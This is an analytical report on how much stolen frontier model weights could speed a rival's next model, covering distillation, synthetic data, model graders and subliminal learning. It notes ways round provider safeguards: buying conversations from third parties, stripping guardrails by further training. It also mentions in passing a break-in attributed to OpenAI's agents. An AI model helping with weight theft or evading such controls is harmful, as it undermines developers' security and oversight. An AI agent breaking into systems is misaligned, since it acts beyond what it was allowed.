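# Using a stolen frontier model to help build its successors

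## What a stolen model can contribute to the next one

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable models of its time. Training produces a very large file of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone with a copy of that file and enough suitable hardware can run the model. They can also use it to help build another model, since it can write training material, score the new model's attempts and help engineers with code. A rival company or state that steals the weights and uses them this way should finish its own next model sooner than it otherwise would, and the question is how much sooner.

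Nobody has publicly documented a case that would settle what a stolen model can contribute to the next one. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, counted at least one leak and arguably two, citing press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. Both models ended up online for anybody to use, so neither leak gave one rival an edge over the rest.

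The break-ins of 2026 do not fill the gap either. A Reuters investigation, published in The Indian Express as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, describes intruders reaching employees' accounts and OpenAI's main store of code, but OpenAI says that store does not hold the weights. Hackers reached some partly built models at Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for others, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which does not name the models' owners. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models, but the best-known complaints behind such claims are about answers collected through accounts. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that "theft" does not accurately describe that practice.

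### How developers build a model, and where another model fits in

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of research on general-purpose AI, divides model development into stages that overlap in practice. Developers first gather text, code and images, much of it from the internet, and remove duplicates and harmful material. In pretraining, the new model trains on billions or trillions of examples and, for text, learns to predict what comes next. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but is poor at following instructions.

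Post-training makes the base model usable. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on example prompts with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, each attempt is scored, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what scored well. The scores can come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from automatic checks of whether the answer is correct.

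Most of the computing money goes to work that precedes the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D computing budget in 2024, or roughly $500 million out of $5 billion. They put the share at 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. The rest went to experiments at various scales, models that were never released, and synthetic data (training material that a model writes or rewrites). The error bars are wide, but final runs took a minority of the budget at all three companies.

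A second, stronger model can help at several of these points. Its most direct use is to write training data. In what the industry calls distillation, the developer sends the stronger model (the teacher) a large set of prompts, keeps the answers that pass some check, and fine-tunes its own model (the student) on them. The teacher can also rewrite web pages into cleaner text for pretraining, or invent new problems for the student to practise on.

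During reinforcement learning, a developer can have a model grade the student's attempts at tasks that are hard to check automatically. A simple program can test whether code runs, but not whether an essay is clear or a research plan is sensible. A model can also label data by marking which web pages are worth keeping, how hard a problem is, or which of two stored answers is better. Bengio and colleagues note that data curation and some fine-tuning methods still take a lot of human labour for this labelling, so a capable model saves wages and time.

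A stolen model can also help the engineers by writing code for their experiments, monitoring the runs, and explaining why a run failed. This help applies to the part of the budget that Denain and Wu found to be largest. It does not by itself reduce the hardware an experiment needs, although a good assistant might help its user avoid running a pointless one.

Weights leave a good deal out, however. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and by its author's admission hasty list of motives, points out that they reveal a model's architecture but not much about how its developer trained it. A separate report by RAND locates that know-how in code, documents, communications and people's heads. So a thief who takes only the weights gets the teacher without the recipe that produced it. (Banerjee adds that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the secrets too.)

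A stolen model also can't provide all the training its successor needs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), drawing on the researcher Nathan Lambert, argues that strong reasoning across many kinds of task typically requires large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the successor learns from its own trial and error. The thief would still have to build the practice environments and pay for the training runs.

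### The one-time gain and the speed-up

A thief that runs the stolen model on its own servers and sells access to it, but trains nothing, makes a one-time capability gain. It reaches the victim's level on the day the service opens, and a year later it is still at that level and no closer to its next model.

The other thief never gives customers access to the stolen model and uses it only to write examples and grade attempts for a model of its own. Outsiders notice nothing at first. But if the thief's next model reaches a given level in ten months instead of the fourteen it would otherwise have needed, the theft has produced a successor speed-up of four months. A real thief would presumably do both, but the two effects need separate accounts because a sudden jump in a rival's capabilities is little guide to when its next generation will arrive.

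Much security writing about stolen weights concerns the one-time gain. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says that a thief replicates the model's capabilities without doing the underlying research, and could erase what may be years of technological advantage. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that this gain would be worth less if training budgets level off and developers instead spend ever more computing power each time a model answers. Stolen weights would then be worth only what it would cost to train such a model, which Ord expects to fall about fourfold a year, and the thief would still have to pay for every answer. Banerjee similarly doubts that selling public access to a stolen model would make money, because the original developer has more chips and lower costs.

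Running costs matter far less to a thief who wants training data. In 2024, RAND estimated that running a model cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Epoch AI estimates that distilling DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, takes around 4 billion tokens of data. Generating that much would cost at most $20,000 at RAND's rate. Today's largest models may well cost much more to run, but even at a hundred times that rate, the data would cost $2 million, compared with the $141 million that MiniMax spent on R&D computing in a year.

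### Saved work and a faster pace

A stolen model speeds up work on its successor in two ways, which behave differently over time. Ready-made data and grades remove a fixed amount of work. If the thief would have needed ten weeks to collect and check a set of worked solutions, and the stolen model supplies an equally good set overnight, the thief saves ten weeks, whether the whole project was going to take one year or three.

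Research assistance from a stolen model speeds up all later work, so it saves more time on longer tasks. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of future AI development, measures this speedup with the AI R&D progress multiplier, the number of weeks of unaided algorithmic progress that a developer makes in one week with AI help. At a multiplier of 1.5, one week with AI yields as much progress as a week and a half without it. A multiplier of 1.25 would shorten 60 weeks of algorithmic work to 48, about the same as a fixed saving of 10 weeks. It would shorten 120 weeks of work to 96, while the fixed saving would shorten it only to 110.

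Three features of the definition are easy to miss:

- It includes the time that experiments take to run. An assistant that doubles the speed of coding does not give a multiplier of 2 if the team spends half its week waiting for results.
- It measures speed relative to what the same developer would have managed unaided. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress can slow down in absolute terms while the multiplier stays high.
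- It covers better algorithms only, which *AI 2027* reckons at about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, so a multiplier of 1.5 speeds up progress as a whole by something like a quarter if the supply of chips grows as before.

The division is not exact. A grader is used throughout every reinforcement-learning run, so it saves a little labour each time and might also let a team try more ideas per month. The multiplier also depends on hardware. Epoch AI observes that companies with more computing power can run more copies of the best models on their own research. A thief short of chips would therefore get a lower multiplier from the same weights, even with plenty of capacity to write a training set.

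### What the thief would have used anyway

A speed-up is always a speed-up over something. There are four plausible baselines:

- No model at all. This gives the largest figure, and it is the comparison that the multiplier makes by definition. Hardly any serious developer is still in that position.
- The thief's own latest model. For a company close behind the frontier, this may already do much of the labelling and coding.
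- An open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for download. Moonshot, a Chinese company, concedes that its open-weight Kimi K3 trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. It also says that K3 beat some of those companies' advanced models at rebuilding software projects from scratch.
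- Paid access to a rival's model, through an ordinary account or an intermediary.

The theft adds only the difference between the stolen model and the best alternative available to the thief. Suppose the stolen model makes algorithmic work 1.5 times as fast, and the thief's own model already made it 1.3 times as fast. The theft then speeds up the work by about 15% (1.5/1.3), and quoting the full 50% would include help the thief already had. The best alternative can also vary with the job. A downloaded model might label web pages as well as a stolen one but be much worse at designing experiments. Banerjee concludes more generally that if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind, frontier weights are not worth that much at the margin.

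Followers also learn from publications, rumours and the bare knowledge that something is possible, so fast following is not in itself evidence of a powerful teacher model. Denain and Wu list these sources among the ways a lagging company can skip costly experiments. If followers do skip them, final training runs should take up a larger share of their budgets than of frontier companies' budgets. Compared with OpenAI's 9.6%, MiniMax's 22.6% fits that prediction and Z.ai's 12.3% does not clearly fit it, but Denain and Wu decline to conclude much from three companies.

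### What possession adds to paid access

Paid access can let a rival use the same model and obtain its outputs, but the provider controls the terms. OpenAI does not allow customers to use its outputs to create "imitation frontier AI models", according to a memo quoted in The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that the leading American companies monitor for misuse and try to prevent it, with mixed success. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also begun to share information about suspected copying, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

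A thief has no account that a provider can ban, and only its own chips limit how much it can use the model. How much this helps depends on how well providers' controls work against everyone else. Those controls have at least one weakness. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers direct collection fairly simple to stop but the purchase of conversations from third parties much harder to catch.

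A provider that controls the service could also secretly give a suspected copier slightly worse answers, and the copier might find out only after training on them. Safeguards can block legitimate work too. CBS News reports that when the AI company Hugging Face investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents, guardrails on Claude models blocked its attempts at reverse engineering, and it turned to open-weight models. Someone who holds a model's weights can remove such guardrails with a modest amount of further training. Holding the weights also lets a thief retrain the stolen model as a specialised grader or use it as the starting point for a new model.

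Whoever runs a stolen reasoning model can also read all the intermediate steps it writes out before it answers, which a provider can hide from customers. Copiers evidently want these steps. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI told Congress that Chinese developers had worked on extracting them before moving on to more elaborate methods.

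The holder also sees the output probabilities. At every step, a language model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. After "The soup was too", the probabilities might be 50% for "hot", 30% for "salty" and almost nothing for "Tuesday". A customer who receives only the finished text learns only that the software picked "hot". A student model trained on the probabilities also learns that "salty" was likely, so it gets more information from each token of text. The holder can also compute the probability the teacher assigns to any text, including the student's own output.

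A stolen model may give the largest advantage when it is not for sale. Anthropic limited the rollout of its Mythos model to a handful of technology companies because of its hacking abilities, according to Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*. An ordinary customer could not have used it as a teacher. Banerjee thinks theft makes the most sense for an unreleased model, and imagines an internal system with a multiplier of 5 that a lagging country could use for its own research. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* also singles out internal models that could automate research or supply training data, but neither source offers a measurement.

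A stolen model also has disadvantages compared with paid access. The thief has to supply the hardware to run it and, unlike a paying customer, doesn't get the next release when it comes out.

### Where evidence can come from

Researchers have no theft to examine, so they have to work from similar cases. In laboratory experiments, they can isolate the effect of one type of use by training one student model with a stronger model's data or grades and another without. But a small student model may not respond as a frontier model would. Workplace trials measure how much faster engineers finish a task with AI help, which can differ a lot from how much sooner they finish a whole model.

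The closest evidence comes from frontier developers' records of using their own models to help build successors. However, these records are self-reported, and the developers' staff know the training recipe, which a thief may not. Cases of companies accused of training on rivals' models show how useful a model's outputs are to a commercial developer, but nobody can observe what those companies would have built without them. Developers who build on other people's open-weight models have the same access to the weights as a thief would, but those models are usually somewhat behind the best.

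Economic calculations and theft scenarios can turn such fragments into a number of months, but that number depends heavily on the choice of multiplier and baseline.

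## Experiments on training with model-written data

Writing training data is the easiest use of a stolen model to study without a theft, because any strong model can stand in for the stolen one. Researchers have run enough of these experiments to establish that model-written data can help a great deal. They have also found that data from a stronger model often helps no more than data from a weaker one.

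### Two kinds of pipeline

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives an unusually full account of one pipeline. In it the Chinese company DeepSeek describes how it built its reasoning model R1 and then trained much smaller models on R1's answers. The work went roughly like this:

1. Choose the prompts. DeepSeek collected questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic, mostly ones with an answer that a program or a judge could check. It added everyday requests such as writing and translation.
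2. Generate several answers to each question. For the reasoning questions DeepSeek used a version of R1 from partway through its training.
3. Check the answers. Simple rules can compare a mathematical result with the known one, or run code against tests. Where no rule would do, an older model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the answer against a reference. DeepSeek kept only correct answers and threw out reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read.
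4. Train the student by supervised fine-tuning, with two or three passes over the data.
5. Measure the student on separate tests.

The finished set held about 805,000 examples, half of them mathematics and a quarter code. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, for a total of 4.3 billion. DeepSeek says creating the set cost $10,000 in rented chip time, so the earlier estimate of at most $20,000 for a set of this size was about right.

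Developers would use a stolen model mostly at the second step, but it could help at the others too. DeepSeek had 7,655 competition programming problems with no public tests. It used an older model to write candidate tests, then removed the bad ones by checking them against known correct and incorrect submissions. Writing those tests by hand would have taken programmers a long time.

Pretraining data comes from a different kind of pipeline, in which developers give a model a web page and instruct it to rewrite the page, perhaps as a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), for example, the generator rewrites each page several times as an English encyclopedia article. The rewrites average 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for the originals. Rewrites have no correct answer to check, so developers filter them only lightly.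 They then mix the rewrites with ordinary web text and train a new model on the mixture from scratch.

The volumes are also much larger, often hundreds of billions of tokens. A teacher model supplies the reasoning in a worked answer, but when it rewrites a page, it only arranges the existing facts better. The teacher's ability should therefore matter more for worked answers, and the experiments mostly support this.

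### Worked answers against trial and error

The best-known comparison in *DeepSeek-R1* uses two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, a downloadable base model with 32 billion weights. DeepSeek trained one copy by reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science questions for more than 10,000 steps. It fine-tuned the other on the 800,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly on the first attempt. AIME is an American mathematics competition for strong school students, MATH-500 is an easier set of mathematics problems, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems. The last two rows show DeepSeek's own large models, R1-Zero (trained by reinforcement learning alone) and R1.

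| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| 32B, trained on R1's answers | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 | 50.0 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

A gap of 25 points on AIME is very large for two copies of the same base model. It is also evidence against the old worry that a student trained by imitation picks up its teacher's manner but not its ability, because these tests have right answers and a confident manner doesn't raise the score.

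Still, the gap probably overstates the speed-up a thief would get, because reinforcement learning works much better on large base models, as the third row of the table shows. DeepSeek first tried it on models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME. On its 671-billion-weight base, the same approach raised the AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9% without any worked answers to copy. A thief close to the frontier presumably has a large base model of its own, so its alternative to using a stolen teacher is probably closer to R1-Zero than to the 32B model that stalled at 47%.

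The two 32B runs were also somewhat artificial, because a real developer would start with worked examples and then use reinforcement learning. One run had no worked examples, and the other had no reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek expects would have improved the model substantially.

Ready-made answers could also save calendar time. Training R1-Zero took DeepSeek about 198 hours on 512 chips, and training R1 took about 80 more, so answers that replaced both runs would have saved under twelve days. Frontier runs today are presumably much longer, and the saving would grow with them. Ready-made answers also spare their holder the work of finding out what to run. DeepSeek describes trying and abandoning two approaches, scoring each step of the reasoning separately and using a tree search of the kind that works in chess and Go. But DeepSeek has published its recipe, so a thief in 2026 would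 be spared only the work of finding methods that frontier developers have discovered since and kept secret.

DeepSeek concludes that distillation is effective and takes little compute, but that going beyond the present frontier may still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

### When a teacher saves computing power

Whoever holds the weights can also train a student on the teacher's full output probabilities, as the previous section explained. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured how well this works in pretraining. They trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights, on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula that predicts how good the student will be:

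$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde{L}_S\,d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha'}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

Each L is a loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text. L_S is the student's loss and L_T is the teacher's. N_S is the student's size, and D_S is the number of tokens it trains on. L̃_S is the loss the same student would have reached by ordinary training on the same amount of text. The other letters are positive constants that the researchers fitted to their data.

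The student's loss is therefore the teacher's loss plus a penalty. The last bracket shrinks the penalty as the student gets bigger or trains for longer. The middle part compares the teacher's loss with what the student could have reached alone, and the penalty grows as the teacher pulls ahead. Eventually the penalty grows faster than the teacher's loss falls, and a better teacher produces a worse student, an effect researchers call the capacity gap. This should be less of a problem for a thief than for someone compressing a large model to run on a phone, because the thief's successor is supposed to be at least about as large as the teacher.

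The teacher enters the formula only through its loss, not its size or training data, so for this purpose a thief does not need to know how the victim made the model.

Busbridge and colleagues find that using a teacher model to train a student saves computing power if the teacher already exists or has other uses that justify training it. If a developer has to train a teacher just to produce one student, it always does better to spend all its computing power on the student directly. A thief already has a teacher, and the victim paid to train it.

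The other condition is that the student's training budget stays below a threshold. Given enough text and computing power, ordinary training catches up with distillation and can overtake it. The threshold rises with the size of the student, which favors a thief training a large model, but the experiments stop far short of the frontier. It is unknown whether a run with hundreds of billions of weights and more than ten trillion tokens falls above or below the threshold, though a thief who is short of chips is more likely to be below it.

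The thief would also have to run the teacher over every token of the training text. According to the paper, training the student on a token takes about three times as much compute as running it once. A teacher the same size as the student therefore adds a third to the compute needed for training, and a teacher three times as large doubles it. The method also compares the two models' probabilities over one shared vocabulary, so it doesn't work without changes if the thief's model splits text into different tokens.

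### Rewriting the web

For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than a thousand models, with up to 3 billion weights each, on different mixtures of web text and model-written text. The model-written text included rewrites as clean, well-organised prose, rewrites as questions and answers, and textbook chapters that a model invented from a few keywords.

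With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on model-written textbooks alone was clearly worse. The best share of rewritten text settled at around 30%.

The five- to tenfold speed-up was measured against training on unfiltered web text, which no serious developer uses, so most of it disappears in a comparison with what the thief would have done anyway. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) used a tougher baseline, a carefully selected public collection called DCLM, and many of the older ways of rewriting text failed to beat it. Their own best method raised the average score on 12 tests from 13.8 to 17.2, a solid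 but not revolutionary gain. They also point out that several developers already train on hundreds of billions of model-written tokens, so the benefit is available without a stolen model.

The usefulness of a stolen frontier model for writing training data depends on whether better models write better training text. Kang and colleagues had Llama 3 models of three sizes rewrite the same pages, then trained small students on the results. Students trained on text from the model with 8 billion weights did better than those trained on text from the 3-billion model. Text from the 70-billion model was no better than the 8-billion model's when the pages were rewritten as questions and answers, and it was consistently worse when they were rewritten as clean prose.

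Niklaus and colleagues repeated the test with Google's Gemma 3 models and larger students. The table gives the students' average scores when the generator turned web pages into mathematical word problems with solutions. Each row is a generator and each column is a student. Sizes are numbers of weights, and scores are rounded to one decimal place.

| Generator | Student of 0.5 billion | Student of 1.2 billion | Student of 2.9 billion | Student of 6.2 billion |
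|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 billion | 11.0 | 13.8 | 13.8 | 14.4 |
| 1 billion | 12.1 | 15.3 | 16.0 | 16.9 |
| 4 billion | 11.5 | 15.1 | 14.8 | 16.7 |
| 12 billion | 11.5 | 14.7 | 16.4 | 17.1 |
| 27 billion | 11.5 | 14.8 | 15.7 | 16.7 |

The smallest generator is too weak. Beyond that size, the scores rise and fall without a trend, even though the generator becomes 27 times larger. The two teams disagree about whether the improvement stops at 8 billion weights or 1 billion, but a single ordinary server can run a model of either size.

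The one exception is a more demanding instruction, which asks the generator to plan as an expert would and then rewrite the page in the original author's voice. It worked better with a 4-billion-weight model than with a 1-billion-weight one, so harder rewriting jobs may need better generators. Neither study used a frontier model, and the largest students are still far smaller than commercial models.

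Monotony seems to be part of the reason a bigger model can write worse training text. Niklaus and colleagues compared 1,000 word problems from each of two small models, Qwen 3 and SmolLM2. All of Qwen 3's outputs included the requested problem and solution, while only 68% of SmolLM2's had a complete solution. Yet models trained on the SmolLM2 text did better. Of the Qwen 3 outputs, 115 began with exactly the same words, while the most common opening from SmolLM2 appeared three times. For pretraining, variety seems to matter more than consistently following the instruction.

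### Can a student pass its teacher?

If a model trained to copy another could at best match it, stolen weights could help a thief's own model catch up with the victim's but never pass it, and the victim would have a newer model by the time the thief's was ready.

This argument assumes that the student copies the teacher's average answer, but a good pipeline selects the correct answers for training. Suppose the teacher solves a problem only one time in ten. If it tries 16 times, there is an 81% chance that at least one attempt succeeds, and a checker can pick that one out. The student then trains on a correct solution to a problem that the teacher usually gets wrong.

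R1's results on AIME 2024 give an idea of how much a student could improve on its teacher. R1 gets 79.8% of the problems right in a single attempt. Taking the most common answer from many attempts, which needs no checker, raises that to 86.7%. With 64 attempts, at least one is right on 90% of the problems. Longer thinking works similarly, since the teacher can spend thousands of tokens on a problem and the student can learn from the successful result. But R1 still failed to solve 10% of the problems in 64 attempts, so the room for improvement over the teacher is limited.

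DeepSeek's own training came close to directly testing whether a teacher model's ability limits its student's, although *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't present it that way. After the first full round of reinforcement learning, the company collected the resulting model's correct answers and used them, with some other material, to fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model. The student solved 33.2% of hard programming problems, compared with 30.4% for its teacher. On problems of medium difficulty the two were about level, at 81.4% and 81.8%. Another round of reinforcement learning raised the student's scores to 34.4% on hard problems and 83.5% on medium ones. The differences are small and some may be noise, and teacher and student had the same base model. But the student does not seem to have lost anything by training on its teacher's answers, and it could still improve afterwards.

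The smaller Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers all stayed below R1 on the tests that both took. They are a fraction of its size, so this is no great surprise. Busbridge and colleagues, who sometimes gave a large student a small teacher, did see students come out ahead. (Their formula has no room for this: the penalty is always positive, so the predicted student can only approach its teacher from below. It is best to treat the formula as a good approximation and not as a law about ceilings.)

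A thief could therefore train a student model that surpasses the stolen one, but this would require a way to check the model-written data, a student with enough capacity, and probably some reinforcement learning on the student itself. Without these, matching the stolen model would be a good result.

A more pessimistic theory is that model-written data makes the student worse. In 2023, Shumailov and colleagues formally described "model collapse", in which each generation of models trains on the output of the one before, rare words and unusual ideas drop out, and quality declines. In later theoretical work, recounted by Kang and colleagues, Dohmatob and colleagues argued that even one round of training on synthetic data does damage, and reported collapse in a small model when as little as 1% of its training text was synthetic.

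Kang and colleagues looked for this in their own much larger experiments and found no sign of it with rewritten web text. Training on the invented textbooks did produce much the result the theory predicts, particularly when there was little data. Perhaps the difference is that a rewritten page is still based on something a human wrote. A thief who trains one new model on a mixture of checked answers, rewrites and plenty of real text is far from the conditions that cause the worst collapse. A developer that trained each model on the previous one's output for several generations would be closer to them, but Kang and colleagues did not test that.

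### What passes through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, which is especially relevant to thieves. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, and fine-tune a student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then names cats far more often than it did before. Cloud and colleagues found the effect for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes in an open-weight Qwen model, and found it reliably in several OpenAI models.

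Skills can pass from teacher to student this way, as can preferences such as a liking for cats. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher trained to count the letters in words, which it did with 97.6% accuracy. A student trained only on this teacher's answers to unrelated instructions also got better at counting letters, reaching 59.8% in the best set-up, about 32 points above where it started. If a thief's model could also pick up unrelated skills from any data the stolen model wrote, the theft would be worth more than the pipelines above suggest.

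Subliminal learning normally works only when the teacher and student start from the same base model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) summarises a mathematical explanation from Cloud and colleagues. If the two models begin with identical weights, training the student on the teacher's outputs pushes the student's weights in roughly the direction the teacher's have already moved, whatever the outputs are about. With different starting weights, there is no reason for that push to move the student in a useful direction.

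Most tests have found no transfer between unrelated model families. In *Beyond Owls*, a student from the unrelated Nemotron family scored 9.8% at counting letters before the same training and 9.5% after it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no sign of transfer between the Qwen and OLMo families, in either direction, in trials with cats, dogs and tigers. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, which used raw base models instead of finished chat models, found that the effect did not require the same starting weights, training text or even architecture. I don't know how to reconcile these results, but chat training may explain the difference.

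The effect is also fragile. According to *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), it is strong in Qwen, weaker in Gemma, and essentially absent in Ministral. Nief and colleagues saw it with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains a small add-on, but not when they changed all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the top of the conversation. In one case the student named wolves 50.4% of the time under the instructions it had trained with, 12.9% with none, and 8.9% before any training.

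A thief whose own model has a different origin should not count on gaining anything from unrelated data, but it can still gain plenty from relevant data. For example, R1 was built on DeepSeek's own base model, yet training on its worked answers improved both Qwen and Llama models. Unrelated data, such as lists of numbers, might work for a thief that builds its successor directly on the stolen weights, but that successor would already inherit the stolen model's skills and habits.

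### What a frontier teacher adds to a free one

The weights of R1 and of stronger models released since are free to download. A stolen teacher model's advantage over these varies a lot with the kind of data.

A stolen frontier model adds almost nothing for rewriting web pages, and it might even cost the thief more than a small model would. Niklaus and colleagues used a model with 1.7 billion weights to produce 486 billion tokens of rewritten web text in about 14,700 chip-hours, which is roughly $30,000 at $2 an hour. Producing the same volume with the stolen model would cost $2.4 million at RAND's rate of half a cent per thousand tokens.

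It is harder to judge how much a stronger model helps when it writes textbooks from scratch. These have no source page, so the model's own knowledge should matter more, and a frontier model would make fewer mistakes. But Kang and colleagues varied the strength of the generator only for rewritten text, so a stronger model may still produce better textbooks for training. The same is true of the long reasoning examples that some developers now add between pretraining and fine-tuning.

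Anyone can get output probabilities from an open-weight model, so the thief's only gain here is the difference in loss between the stolen model and an open-weight teacher. The formula of Busbridge and colleagues implies that a large student would keep most of that gain, while a small one would lose some or all of it to the capacity gap.

When a program can check the worked answers, the stolen model's advantage as a teacher depends on how hard the questions are. If both teachers can solve a problem, the checker passes both answers and the stolen model adds little. If the free teacher solves it one time in a hundred and the stolen one solves it one time in four, the free teacher needs 25 times as many attempts. At RAND's rate and R1's average length, correct answers to 100,000 such problems would cost about $270,000 from the free teacher and $11,000 from the stolen one. A company or a state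 would be unlikely to break into a data centre to save about $260,000.

The stolen teacher becomes valuable on problems that the free one never solves, even after many attempts. It is also valuable on problems the free one solves very rarely, because lucky guesses then make up more of the answers that pass the checker. These hardest problems are probably the ones a frontier successor most needs to practise on, but they are a small part of the data. I know of no experiment that compares training the same large student on a frontier teacher's answers with training it on a good open-weight teacher's answers.

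When answers can't be checked, the thief can't make up for a weaker teacher model by generating more attempts. A hundred research plans don't help someone who can't tell which is best. The student model gets answers of about the teacher's average quality, so a better teacher should help directly. DeepSeek had V3 write out the reasoning for some tasks of this kind in its own training data, then paid people to review the results by hand.

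## Experiments on models as graders and labellers

A stolen model can also help by scoring the successor's attempts during reinforcement learning or labelling its training text, without writing anything for the successor to copy.

### One step of training with a grader

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation, a method that DeepSeek introduced in 2024. With a rubric, a single step goes like this:

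1. The student writes a group of answers to one prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used groups of 16.
2. The grader checks each answer against the rubric, a list of things that a good answer to this prompt should contain. Each item is worth a number of points.
3. A program adds up the points for the items that the answer meets and divides by the total available.
4. The program compares each score with the average for the group.
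5. Training adjusts the student so that above-average answers become more likely and below-average ones less likely.

The third and fourth steps use these two formulas:

$$r_i=\frac{\sum_j p_j\,c_{ij}}{\sum_j p_j}\qquad\qquad A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Here p_j is the number of points for item j, and c_ij is 1 if answer i meets that item and 0 if it doesn't. Answer i has a score, r_i, and an advantage, A_i, which determines how much training raises or lowers the answer's probability.

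One of Gunjal and colleagues' prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood has become dangerously acidic. A simplified rubric might give 1 point for a safe first dose, 0.7 for explaining why doctors correct only part of the problem at first, and 0.3 for noting how severe the case is. Suppose the student writes four answers:

| Answer | Safe dose | Explanation | Severity | Score | Advantage |
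|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | 1.00 | +1.14 |
| B | yes | yes | no | 0.85 | +0.68 |
| C | yes | no | no | 0.50 | −0.38 |
| D | no | no | yes | 0.15 | −1.44 |

The average score is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.329. Answer C gives a safe dose, but training still makes it less likely because the student has also produced better answers.

Adding 0.1 to all four scores would leave the advantages unchanged, so a generous grader does no harm if it is equally generous to every answer. If all four answers got the same score, every advantage would be zero and the student would learn nothing from the prompt. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore counts how often a grader gives a whole group identical scores. The developer needs a grader that can tell apart several answers by the same student, which may all be quite similar.

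### How much a better grader helps

In *RLAIF* (2023), Lee and colleagues trained one student model on people's judgements of which summary was better and another on a model's judgements. Readers preferred the first student's summaries to those of a student without this training 73% of the time, and the second student's 71% of the time. The model was therefore about as useful a judge as the people were.

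Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics instead of simple preferences. They trained a student model with 7 billion weights, using OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and tested the student on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with scoring rubrics written by physicians.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on experts' answers | 20.4% |
| Grader gives a mark out of ten | 23.9% |
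| Grader gives a mark after seeing a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

The comparison somewhat favours rubrics, because HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics. Even so, the model-written rubrics did as well as the human ones when the model had a good answer to work from, and experts would need a long time to write 20,000 rubrics by hand.

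Gunjal and colleagues also varied the model that wrote the rubrics, without giving it reference answers. Rubrics from GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2%, compared with 31.9% for rubrics from a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. Adding reference answers made a larger difference than using a stronger model, raising the score with o3-mini's rubrics from 32.4% to 35.9%. A stolen frontier model might therefore help most by writing good reference answers for the rubrics to be based on.

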